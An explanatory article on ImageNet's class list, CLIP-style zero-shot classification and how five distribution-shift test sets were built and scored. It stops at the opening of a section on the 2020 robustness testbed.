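# ImageNet distribution-shift test sets for zero-shot vision-language models, and how their classes are matched

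## ImageNet's classes, zero-shot classification and distribution shift

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that computer vision researchers use to train and rank image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. In 2019 and 2020, several groups built test sets that use some or all of ImageNet's classes but take their pictures from elsewhere. Five of these, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, became the usual check on whether a classifier's ImageNet score carries over to other pictures of the same things.

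The five sets gained a second use in 2021, when OpenAI published CLIP, a vision-language model that learns from captioned images and can classify ImageNet's pictures without training on ImageNet. CLIP lost much less accuracy on the five sets than earlier models with the same ImageNet accuracy, and researchers have since used such scores as evidence of robustness. Interpreting these scores requires knowing where ImageNet's classes came from and how a model like CLIP picks one.

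### A thousand synsets

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a lexical database of English. WordNet groups words that share a meaning into a synset and arranges the synsets in a hierarchy, where "whippet" is below "dog" and "dog" is below "animal". *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122 images under 21,841 synsets in the full collection. The organisers of a yearly competition that began in 2010 picked 1,000 of the synsets. From here on, "ImageNet" means this smaller dataset, ImageNet-1k.

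The organisers drew the first 1,000 synsets at random and removed obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they changed 321 classes, partly to remove those such as "New Zealand beach" that have no clear outline in a picture. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. The list has not changed since, and it includes 120 dog breeds. It has no class "dog", because no class may be an ancestor of another in the hierarchy. A later test set with the plain label "dog" therefore has no single ImageNet class to match it.

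The ImageNet team collected candidate images for each class by entering the class's synonyms into several image search engines. They also added words from parent synsets to the queries ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw batches of these images with the synset's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained the object. At least ten workers voted on each image in an initial sample from each class. The team used their level of agreement to estimate how many votes the remaining images needed, perhaps five for "Burmese cat" and fewer for "cat".

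The workers only confirmed or rejected a label that the search had proposed. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that the workers saw no alternatives, so a worker could approve "polecat" without learning that "black-footed ferret" was also on the list. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors, but Kisel and colleagues later found classes in which most labels are wrong.

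The dataset has three parts:

| Part | Images | Images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,281,167 | 732 to 1,300 |
| Validation | 50,000 | 50 |
| Test | 100,000 | 100 |

The organisers never released the labels of the competition's test images, so researchers measure accuracy on the 50,000 validation images and call it "ImageNet accuracy". Each class has 50 validation images, so one image changes the accuracy for its class by two percentage points.

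Each picture carries one label, even if it shows several things. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture with a strawberry and an apple in it and the label "strawberry": a program has no way to tell which of the two fruits the label names. The competition dealt with this by letting a program submit five guesses and counting the picture as correct if any of them matched (top-5). Work on distribution shift mostly uses the stricter top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the single highest-scoring class is the labelled one:

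$$\mathrm{acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of picture $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's top class, and the bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Top-1 error is 100% minus top-1 accuracy. Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of validation images show objects from more than one class. On those images, a model can correctly name an object in the picture and still be marked wrong.

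### How a zero-shot classifier works

An ordinary ImageNet classifier ends in a layer with 1,000 outputs, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Training sets the weights of each output, so an evaluator cannot add a class without further training, but can ignore some outputs or pool several into one.

CLIP has no such layer. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes two networks trained together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. The text encoder turns text into an arrow in the same space. At each step the networks process a batch of 32,768 pairs, and training adjusts them so that each image's arrow points the same way as the arrow of its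 own text and away from the arrows of the other texts in the batch. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows align, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

This gives a way to classify pictures from class names alone:

1. Write down the candidate list, the names of the classes among which the model may choose.
2. Put each name into a set of prompt templates, such as "A photo of a {label}." or "A photo of a big {label}".
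3. Run every prompt through the text encoder, average the embeddings that belong to one class, and scale the average to length one. Each class now has one vector.
4. Run the picture through the image encoder and scale its embedding to length one.
5. Compute the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and each class vector, and output the class with the highest.

In symbols, with $v(x)$ for the embedding of picture $x$, $w_c$ for the vector of class $c$ and $C$ for the candidate list, the prediction is

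$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \; \cos\big(v(x),\, w_c\big)$$

The evaluator runs steps 1 to 3 once per dataset and reuses the class vectors for every picture. Together, these vectors have the same mathematical form as the last layer of an ordinary classifier, with one row of weights per class. The text encoder produces these rows, whereas an ImageNet classifier learns them from labelled pictures.

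The choice of prompt templates can change a model's zero-shot accuracy by several points. Captions on the web seldom consist of a single word, so a bare class name is an unusual input for the text encoder. It can also be ambiguous ("crane" is both a bird and a machine). Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over bare names, and that averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5.

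Suppose that a picture has the label "whippet" and that the candidate list has three entries. The similarities are invented:

| Class | Cosine similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Italian greyhound | 0.29 | 88% |
| whippet | 0.27 | 12% |
| lighthouse | 0.12 | almost 0% |

The model outputs "Italian greyhound", which counts as an error. CLIP computes the probabilities by multiplying each similarity by a constant learned in training (100 here, the largest value allowed) and applying the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. This stretches small differences but does not change the ranking, so it does not affect top-1 accuracy.

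If "Italian greyhound" is removed from the list, the highest remaining similarity is 0.27, for "whippet", and the picture counts as correctly classified even though neither it nor the model has changed. The evaluator chooses the candidate list at test time, and a shorter list, or one without easily confused classes, gives a higher score. Any comparison of zero-shot accuracies between two test sets therefore has to take into account which list was used for each.

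In computer vision, "zero-shot" used to mean recognising categories that were absent from the training data. Radford and colleagues use it more broadly, for performance on a dataset that the model did not train on. CLIP is zero-shot on ImageNet only in this broader sense, because its training data covered ImageNet's concepts. Its developers assembled the 400 million pairs by searching for texts that contained any of 500,000 queries, which included every WordNet synset and therefore the names of ImageNet's classes. But CLIP did not train on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. It still reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network that had trained on those images. The best earlier attempt of this kind had reached 11.5%. Those figures are from 2021, and by 2024 Kisel and colleagues had measured 84.61% for an openly available successor.

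### Natural and synthetic shifts

How a test set is collected determines which pictures it is likely to contain. They may come from particular websites or years, and may include drawings as well as photographs. Distribution shift is a difference between two datasets in the pictures they are likely to contain. A classifier may have learned a pattern that holds in one dataset but not in another, such as a certain animal nearly always standing on grass. Its accuracy then falls on the second dataset, even though both contain the same kinds of objects.

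*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes synthetic shifts from natural ones. A synthetic shift alters existing images to test robustness. ImageNet-C, for instance, applies simulated noise, blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression. Stylized versions of ImageNet repaint each photograph in the style of an artwork. Adversarial perturbations change pixel values very slightly, in a pattern computed to make a classifier fail; in one of the paper's tests, no value moved by more than 2 steps out of 255. A natural shift uses unmodified images from another source. All five of the test sets named above are natural in this sense. Sketches count because people drew them for their own reasons, and researchers did not produce them by altering ImageNet photographs.

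Synthetic shifts are easy to produce and exactly defined, but robustness to them was generally a poor predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and measured how far each model's accuracy under a shift exceeded what its ordinary ImageNet score would predict. Among models that had extra training data or used a technique meant to improve robustness, this surplus under image corruptions correlated only weakly with the surplus on ImageNet-V2 (r = 0.24), and the surplus under adversarial perturbations had almost no correlation with the ImageNet-V2 surplus (r = -0.05).

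Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) countered in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that training on artificially distorted pictures can help with real shifts. Combining two such methods cut a ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 53.2% on ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions. But the distortion methods they tried on photographs of shopfronts helped little with a shift from North America to France, where error rates roughly doubled. Taori and colleagues also record the gain on ImageNet-R, so the two papers disagree less than the dispute suggests. Training on distorted images seems to help when the natural shift is in texture and style, and there is little sign that it helps elsewhere.

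### Why the classes have to match

A drop in accuracy from one test set to another is evidence about robustness only if the task stays the same. ImageNet-R covers 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and a ResNet-50 classifies 36.1% of its images correctly. A ResNet-50 scores about 76% on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which suggests a drop of 40 points. Hendrycks and colleagues instead tested the network on ImageNet images from the same 200 classes, where it scored 92.1%, so the drop on matched classes is 56 points.

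The missing 16 points come from the choice of classes. Hendrycks and colleagues picked the 200 classes so that confusing any two would be a gross mistake, and they avoided pairs such as the Norfolk and Norwich terriers, which even careful annotators struggle to tell apart in a cartoon. Chance accuracy is also higher, at 0.5% with 200 classes compared with 0.1% with 1,000. Comparing accuracy on the 200 classes with accuracy on all of ImageNet therefore understates how much the change of pictures lowers accuracy.

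Even when two test sets have the same class names, accuracy can be lower on the second for reasons unrelated to the model, such as worse labels or pictures that nobody could recognise. Taori and colleagues therefore used only natural test sets whose labels people had reviewed thoroughly, arguing that an ideal classifier would then do about as well on them as on ImageNet. Human accuracy on ImageNet-V2 is close to human accuracy on ImageNet, which directly supports the argument for that test set.

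### Out of whose distribution?

Researchers often call the shifted test sets "out-of-distribution" (OOD). A test set is in-distribution for a model if it comes from the same distribution as the model's training data, and OOD otherwise, so the same test set can be OOD for one model and in-distribution for another.

The terms work well enough for a classifier trained on ImageNet. ImageNet's validation set counts as in-distribution, though the match is loose. The organisers gathered the validation pictures up to three years after the training pictures, and Kisel and colleagues found that every validation image labelled "canoe" shows a kayak and that 34 of the 50 planetarium images show the same building in Buenos Aires. ImageNet-R is clearly OOD for such a classifier, because ImageNet's annotators had instructions to accept only photographs, not paintings or drawings. Hendrycks and colleagues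 noted that the same does not hold for a network pretrained on a billion Instagram images, since people post renditions on Instagram.

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) remark in *Quality Not Quantity* that it is unclear what counts as in-distribution for a model like CLIP, which is trained on a huge, general collection from the web. They therefore define robustness without reference to the training data, as the difference in accuracy between two related test sets, such as ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch. This makes robustness measurable, but the choice of the first test set can still determine the result.

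*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows that how robust a model looks depends on which test set is used as the reference. The paper compares 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. Among models with equal ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models generally did better on ImageNet-V2 and so looked more robust. When models were instead matched by their accuracy on a test set drawn from YFCC, the ImageNet models mostly did better. Each group looks robust when the reference comes from data it wasn't trained on, because its low accuracy there makes its ImageNet-V2 accuracy look high by comparison.

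Radford and colleagues expected CLIP to lose less accuracy than models trained on ImageNet when the images change, because a zero-shot model has not been trained on ImageNet and so cannot exploit patterns specific to it. They cautioned in a footnote that such a model can still exploit patterns that its own training data shares with the test set. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so outside researchers cannot directly check how much it has in common with the test set.

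## Five test sets built in 2019 and 2020

### ImageNet-V2: repeating the original procedure

By 2019, researchers had been comparing classifiers on the same 50,000 validation images for most of a decade. They kept the designs and settings that scored well, so published scores may have overstated how well the models would do on new pictures, an effect called adaptive overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested for it in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a second ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. A classifier that had not overfitted should score about the same on both sets.

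A difference between the two scores can have three causes. Write $L$ for a model's error, $S$ and $S'$ for the old and the new test set, and $D$ and $D'$ for the distributions that they come from. Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The first bracket is adaptive overfitting, the second is a systematic difference between the pictures the two procedures tend to produce, and the third is random sampling error. With 10,000 test images, sampling error can move a score by about one point either way (at 95% confidence), so any much larger drop must come from overfitting or from a difference in the pictures.

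The team worked in six steps:

1. They chose to copy the validation set, the part on which researchers report accuracy. Its pictures come almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr.
2. They searched Flickr for each synonym in a class's synset and downloaded up to 100 pictures per class. They took pictures from the year after July 2012, when the final competition data came out, because ImageNet might already have used up the good pictures from earlier years. They sorted the results by upload date, since Flickr's "relevance" order might itself depend on a model trained on ImageNet. Some classes needed a second year or translated search terms. The result was a pool of 208,145 candidates.
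3. Workers on Mechanical Turk checked the candidates in grids of 48, with much the same instructions as for ImageNet. At least ten workers judged each picture. Every grid also contained a few of ImageNet's own validation images, so the team could see how often the same workers accepted those.
4. The team removed near-copies of ImageNet pictures. They compared candidates with ImageNet under three measures of similarity and checked the closest pairs by eye.
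5. They sampled ten pictures for each of the 1,000 classes.
6. They looked through the whole set, replaced pictures with wrong labels, and repeated this until nothing changed, which took 33 rounds.

The fifth step mattered most. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who marked it as showing its class. Frequencies were mostly above 0.8 for "African elephant" but much lower for "nail", because many workers took the class to mean fingernails rather than the fastener. To copy this variation, Recht and colleagues sorted each class's validation images into five bands of selection frequency and drew the ten new images in the same proportions. If half of a class's validation images had a frequency of 0.8 or more, so did five of its ten new ones.

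They called this version MatchedFrequency. They also made two easier versions from the same pool, each with 10,000 images:

| Version | Rule for choosing ten pictures per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same mix of frequencies as the validation set | 0.73 | -11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | Any picture with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | -3.2 points |
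| TopImages | The ten pictures with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

In later work, "ImageNet-V2" on its own normally means MatchedFrequency. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that MatchedFrequency is the only one of the three versions designed to replicate the validation set.

Every model lost accuracy on MatchedFrequency. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 67.0%, and AlexNet, an early deep network, from 56.5% to 44.0%. The order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line described the relation well:

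$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2\%$$

A model that scores 70% on the old set should score about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scores 80% should score about 68.6%, so a ten-point lead grows to about eleven. Adaptive overfitting would be expected to shrink the lead, because later models had benefited from more rounds of tuning on the validation set and should have lost more accuracy than early ones. Recht and colleagues therefore thought overfitting was an unlikely cause of the drop, although they could not exclude a form of it that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

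They concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. The two easier versions support this. The labels in all three versions had passed the same review, yet average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the hardest and the easiest. That is about as large as the spread between the best and worst networks in their comparison, excluding AlexNet and similar models.

Recht and colleagues also worked out how harder pictures alone could put all models on a line. Suppose that every picture has a difficulty $\tau$, normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that model $j$ has a skill $s_j$. Let the chance of a correct answer be $\Phi(s_j - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Averaging over the pictures gives the model's accuracy:

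$$\mathrm{acc}_j = \Phi\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

The inverse of $\Phi$ turns the accuracies on two test sets into linear functions of skill, so each transformed accuracy is a linear function of the other. A harder test set has a larger $\mu$, which lowers every model's accuracy without changing their ranking. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim it is the true explanation.

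### How much of the drop comes from noisy votes

The new pictures were harder even though the team tried to match selection frequencies. Engstrom and colleagues argue that the matching fell short because the votes of ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would accept a picture.

They compare it to matching coins from two piles, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time. That coin matches the rigged coins on those flips, but it will land heads only about half the time over the next ten.

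Flickr pictures behave in a similar way. ImageNet's validation images had already passed one screening by workers, while the new pool still contained many unclear or irrelevant pictures. A high score from ten workers is therefore more likely to be a lucky score if the picture comes from the pool than if it comes from ImageNet. In symbols, let $s$ be a picture's true selection frequency and $\hat{s}$ the measured one. For a picture from source $i$ (ImageNet or Flickr),

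$$p_i(s \mid \hat{s}) = \frac{p_i(s)\, p(\hat{s} \mid s)}{p_i(\hat{s})}$$

The measurement error $p(\hat{s} \mid s)$ is the same for both sources, but the distribution of true frequencies, $p_i(s)$, differs. Two pictures with the same measured frequency, one from each source, are therefore likely to have different true frequencies, and the Flickr picture's is probably lower.

Engstrom and colleagues show the size of the effect in a simplified model, where the true frequencies of Flickr pictures follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and those of ImageNet pictures follow the same distribution with $\alpha$ raised by one. If $n$ workers judge each picture, the matched set has the distribution

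$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) \;+\; \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten workers, the result is 71% ImageNet-like and 29% like the unscreened pool. With forty workers, the ImageNet-like share rises to 91%. Adding workers reduces the bias, but some remains with any finite number of them.

To see whether this had happened, they collected new votes on all of ImageNet-V2 and part of the validation set, with 40 workers for each picture. Recht and colleagues had measured average frequencies of 71% for ImageNet and 73% for ImageNet-V2. The new averages were 85.2% and 80.7%, which put ImageNet-V2 more than four points below ImageNet. Both averages probably rose because the workers were better qualified. Workers could not tell which set a picture came from, so the change in procedure is unlikely to have favoured either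 set.

The original votes also suggest that noise made the new set harder. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five votes per picture instead of ten, the average drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points. They also chose pictures using half of the votes and checked the choice with the other half, and found that the first half overstated the true frequencies by two to three points.

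They then estimated how models would score if ImageNet-V2 had the same true frequencies as the validation set. Their estimates used progressively stronger corrections:

| Method | Remaining drop |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting the pictures by the new votes | 5.7 points |
| The same, with a standard correction for the noise in 40 votes (the jackknife) | 4.6 points |
| A fitted statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 points, give or take 1.5 |

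By the last estimate, about 8 of the 11.7 points come from pictures that workers in general accept less often. The correction also weakens the argument against overfitting, because the slope of the line becomes 1.01 ± 0.09 and it is no longer clear that better models lose less. The remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting or from some other difference between the pictures, and the data cannot separate the two.

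The figure of 3.6 depends on a statistical model whose details may be wrong, though Engstrom and colleagues found that it changed little when they gave the model more or fewer free parameters. They also name two biases they did not correct for, and correcting for either would probably reduce the unexplained part. The first is that some workers accept more pictures than others regardless of what the pictures show, which adds noise. The second is that the validation images had been screened by both ImageNet's original workers and the workers of 2018, while the new pictures had been screened only by the latter.

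Much of the 11.7-point drop on ImageNet-V2 therefore comes from less obvious pictures, an effect the matching was supposed to rule out, though people can still recognise those pictures. The accuracies that models get on ImageNet-V2 are unchanged, and the two teams agree that models do worse on pictures with lower selection frequencies. The problem affects comparisons between two models less than it affects the drop, because both models face the same pictures. With only ten pictures per class, however, a single picture moves the accuracy for its class by ten points, so ImageNet-V2 is a poor measure of accuracy on individual classes.

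### ObjectNet: photographs taken for the test

ImageNet-V2 kept Flickr as its source, so its images still reflect how people tend to photograph things and what they post online. If people mostly photograph chairs upright and indoors, a classifier can score well by recognising the room. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues built *ObjectNet* to break such links. They note that scientific experiments use controls to prevent subjects from solving a task through a trivial correlation, and that large vision datasets had lacked such controls.

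ObjectNet consists of new photographs with random backgrounds, object rotations and viewpoints. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) says that Mechanical Turk workers took them with a mobile app. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 classes, but only 113 of those classes, with 18,574 images, are also in ImageNet. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has no outputs for the other 200 classes, so a comparison with ImageNet accuracy can use only a little more than a third of the images.

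ObjectNet deliberately has no training set. TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) quotes the researchers as arguing that when one team collects training and test pictures together, the two sets may share patterns that people would not notice but a large model can pick up. The licence also forbids tuning a model on ObjectNet. It allows people to post single images on the web only with a one-pixel red border, which should make copies easier to recognise.

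*ObjectNet* reports that, in the first tests, object detectors performed 40% to 45% worse on its pictures than on other benchmarks. People generally have no trouble with the pictures, according to TechTalks, though a few are confusing even to them.

In *ObjectNet Dataset*, Borji (2020) objected that the original evaluation gave the models whole scenes. Many ObjectNet pictures show several objects, while ImageNet's often show a single isolated one, so the difficulty with ImageNet's picture of a strawberry and an apple should arise more often in ObjectNet.

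When Borji ran the models on isolated objects instead of whole scenes, using the same code, performance rose by about 20% to 30%. The improvement was smaller relative to the results Barbu and colleagues had published, recovering about 10% to 15% of the loss. Borji still found a very large drop and agreed with Barbu and colleagues that the models generalise badly to these pictures. The objection therefore mainly concerns the size of the drop, part of which arises because pictures with several objects were scored against a single accepted answer.

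Although ObjectNet's backgrounds are random, *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020), another version of Borji's paper, notes that the set has biases of its own. It consists of indoor objects that many people own and can move, and that are neither very large nor very small. This rules out all 120 of ImageNet's dog breeds. A good score on ObjectNet is therefore evidence about how well a model recognises household objects from odd angles, but provides little evidence about how well it recognises animals under the same conditions.

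### ImageNet-Sketch: shape without colour or texture

Another worry was that classifiers rely on small patches of a picture and pay little attention to the shape of the whole object. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) opens with the example of tortoises and sea turtles. A person can tell them apart by the shell and the feet. But photographs mostly show tortoises on land and sea turtles in the sea, so a classifier can identify a sea turtle from a patch of water. It would then probably misclassify a tortoise in the sea.

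Wang and colleagues had developed a training method that discourages this. They attached small side classifiers to an early layer of a network and had them guess the class from one patch at a time. Training then adjusted the early layer so that these guesses failed while the network's final answer stayed correct. To test the method they wanted pictures with little useful colour or texture, and existing collections of sketches had at most a few hundred classes. They therefore built one that covered all of ImageNet:

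1. For each of the 1,000 classes they searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, with results limited to black and white.
2. They took 100 results per class and deleted by hand the irrelevant ones and those that showed a similar but different class.
3. If fewer than 50 pictures were left, they filled the gap with flipped and rotated copies.

The target was 50 pictures per class and 50,000 in total, the same size as ImageNet's validation set. The actual total seems to be slightly higher. In the paper's test, AlexNet classified 6,123 pictures correctly, an accuracy of 12.04%, which implies a total of about 50,900.

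The 12% is the first reported result. Recht and colleagues had measured 56.5% for AlexNet on ImageNet, so the drop is roughly 44 points, though the two teams may not have used identical copies of the network. Both figures use all 1,000 classes, so the drop is not due to a shorter candidate list. The new training method raised accuracy only to 13.1%, or to 15.0% at best when combined with extra distortion of the training pictures.

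Individual errors give some support to the idea that AlexNet relies on patches. It labelled a sketch of a stethoscope "hook", a tricycle "safety pin", and an Afghan hound "swab", the class for mops. The network with the new training got all three right. Wang and colleagues suggest that the curve of the stethoscope looked like a hook and the dog's coat like the head of a mop. However, they picked these examples to fit the hypothesis. Overall, the new network got 1,617 pictures right that AlexNet got wrong, but it also got 1,098 wrong that AlexNet got right.

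The labels were checked less than those of ImageNet-V2, and some faults remained. The team that built ImageNet-R a year later reused the drawings, but first had to remove mirrored duplicates, entirely black pictures, and the whole class "pirate ship", which had the wrong contents. The duplicates come from the third step above and enlarge a class without adding information, because a model that recognises a sketch will usually recognise its mirror image too. These faults are too few to explain a drop of 44 points, but they can matter when two models differ by a fraction of a point or when looking at a single class.

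### ImageNet-A: keeping what a model gets wrong

The three sets above were each built by choosing a kind of picture to collect, and models were tested on them afterwards. For ImageNet-A, *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) instead used a model's errors to decide which pictures to keep. The aim was to measure how well classifiers do without the easy pictures, including those a model can get right from a misleading cue, such as a green pasture behind a cow. This procedure, called adversarial filtering, leaves the pictures unaltered, whereas an adversarial perturbation changes their pixels.

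They began with a list of 200 ImageNet classes, chosen so that confusing any two would be a serious mistake, such as calling a Persian cat a candle. They left out several kinds of class:

- rare ones, such as "snow leopard"
- things whose appearance had changed a lot since 2012, such as "iPod"
- very broad ones, such as "spiral"
- classes that often form the background of a picture, such as "valley"
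- groups that tend to appear together, such as "honeycomb", "bee" and "bee house"

The collection then went as follows:

1. They downloaded pictures for each class from iNaturalist, a website where users post and label wildlife photographs, and from Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo.
2. They ran two versions of a ResNet-50 on every picture. One had further training on the 200 classes alone. The other was an ordinary ImageNet classifier with its other 800 outputs ignored.
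3. Each network looked at ten crops of the picture. If it got any crop right, the team deleted the picture. They also deleted it if either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%.
4. Some errors were very common, such as taking a Persian cat for a lynx. The team kept at most 15 pictures with any one confusion.
5. Graduate students who had memorised the class list chose clear pictures from the remainder, each showing only one of the classes.

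This selection was strict. For "dragonfly", the team downloaded 81,413 pictures, and 8,925 remained after filtering with the two networks. The limit on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452. The students picked 80, about one in a thousand of the original pictures, though they could have picked hundreds more if they had had time. The finished test set has 7,500 images across all classes.

A ResNet-50 trained from scratch and not used in the filtering classified 2.17% of the ImageNet-A images correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on normal ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes, so the drop is close to 90 points. The graduate students scored about 90% on ImageNet-A, which suggests that most labels are correct and that people can recognize most of the pictures.

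Hendrycks and colleagues removed every picture that a ResNet-50 could handle, so a ResNet-50's low score on the rest is built in and does not measure how often the network fails on pictures in general. On dragonflies, the filtering networks failed, by the strict rule above, on 11% of the pictures they saw. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the remaining pictures also fool models that had no part in the filtering. They had not been confident this would happen, because similar filtering of text datasets had produced examples that did not reliably fool other models, even weaker ones.

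Their results partly support the reply. AlexNet scored 1.8%, and DenseNet-121, which has a different design, scored about 2%. Further training on 80% of ImageNet-A did not help a ResNet-50 with the remaining 20%. But among networks trained on the same ImageNet pictures, changes in design raised accuracy substantially. A ResNet-152 reached 6.1%, and the same network with redesigned internal blocks reached 22.4%. DeiT-base, a vision transformer, which does not use the convolutions of a ResNet, reached 28.2%.

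Some ImageNet-A images are difficult for models in general, and some are difficult mainly for networks like the ResNet-50 used to filter them, but the
test set doesn't show the proportion of each. This makes its scores hard to compare with those of the other sets, because a model that makes different errors from a ResNet-50 has an advantage it would not have on a random sample of hard images. The filter also makes the plot of ImageNet-A accuracy against ImageNet accuracy curve, while the same plot for ImageNet-V2 is close to a straight line.

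The pictures still help show how classifiers fail. After viewing tens of thousands of candidates, the team noticed that networks often predicted "hummingbird" when an image contained a hummingbird feeder and "nail" when it contained wood. Predictions for successive frames of a swimming alligator included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. Such errors are consistent with classifiers using the background as a cue, but the observations are informal, and the team did not count how often each kind of error occurs.

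### ImageNet-R: art, toys and other renditions

Dan Hendrycks is also the first author of the ImageNet-R paper. Researchers can use the set's real shift in texture and style to test whether training on distorted pictures helps. It resembles ImageNet-Sketch in purpose but covers far more than black-and-white drawings.

Like ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R uses 200 of ImageNet's classes, for some of the same reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues also required that renditions of each class be common enough to collect. Strawberries met this condition more easily than radiators, which few people paint. Because the team chose the two sets' classes under different conditions, the sets may not contain the same 200 classes, and an evaluator needs a separate candidate list for each.

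The team searched mainly on Flickr, combining class names with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "tattoo", "embroidery" and "video game". For a search like "lighthouse cartoon", Mechanical Turk workers used a modified version of the ImageNet-V2 interface to mark the pictures that showed a rendition of a lighthouse. Graduate students then checked the selected pictures by hand and removed those that had wrong labels or showed more than one of the classes. The team then added the cleaned drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, and the final set has 30,000 images.

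Two features of ImageNet-R's construction affect how to interpret a ResNet-50's 56-point drop on it. First, the shift is not equally strong for every class. ImageNet already contains many renditions of a few classes, such as triceratops, so a classifier trained on it has already been trained on similar images for those classes. Second, ImageNet-R includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so averaging a model's scores on both sets credits a model that is good at line drawings twice for some of the same pictures.

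ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A also respond to quite different improvements. The two papers tried several of the same changes to a ResNet-50, with these gains in accuracy:

| Change | Gain on ImageNet-R | Gain on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier training on ImageNet-21K, a set with about ten times as many labelled pictures | 1.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Training pictures repainted in the style of artworks | 5.4 points | 0.1 points |
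| Training pictures with mixed distortions (AugMix) | 5.0 points | 1.6 points |
| A larger network of the same kind (ResNet-152) | 5.2 points | 3.9 points |

Training on more labelled photographs improved accuracy on hard photographs but hardly at all on the renditions in ImageNet-R. Hendrycks and colleagues attributed the poor ImageNet-R result to ImageNet's exclusion of renditions. Training on repainted pictures helped more with renditions than with hard photographs. A researcher who used only one of these test sets could have misjudged either method.

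The five sets thus differ in size and in the number of classes as well as in the kind of picture:

| Test set | Source of images | Images | Classes | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | Flickr | 10,000 in each of three versions | 1,000 | New photographs, gathered by ImageNet's own procedure |
| ObjectNet | Photographs by Mechanical Turk workers | 50,000, of which 18,574 in shared classes | 313, of which 113 shared with ImageNet | Random background, rotation and viewpoint |
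| ImageNet-Sketch | Google Images | About 50,000 | 1,000 | Black-and-white sketches |
| ImageNet-A | iNaturalist, Flickr, DuckDuckGo | 7,500 | 200 | Photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong |
| ImageNet-R | Mainly Flickr, plus drawings from ImageNet-Sketch | 30,000 | 200 | Paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions |

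## The 2020 testbed: matched class subsets and effective robustness

ImageNet-V2 has 1,000 classes, ImageNet-A has 200, and ObjectNet shares 113 with ImageNet, so a model's raw scores on the three do not show which kind of picture it classifies least accurately. Taori and colleagues had to solve this problem in 2020, when they ran 204 ImageNet models through 213 tests. Later studies of CLIP adopted two controls from this testbed, class matching and effective robustness. Class matching means computing accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted test set over the same classes. Effective robustness compares a model's accuracy on the shifted set with what ordinary models of the same ImageNet accuracy achieve there.

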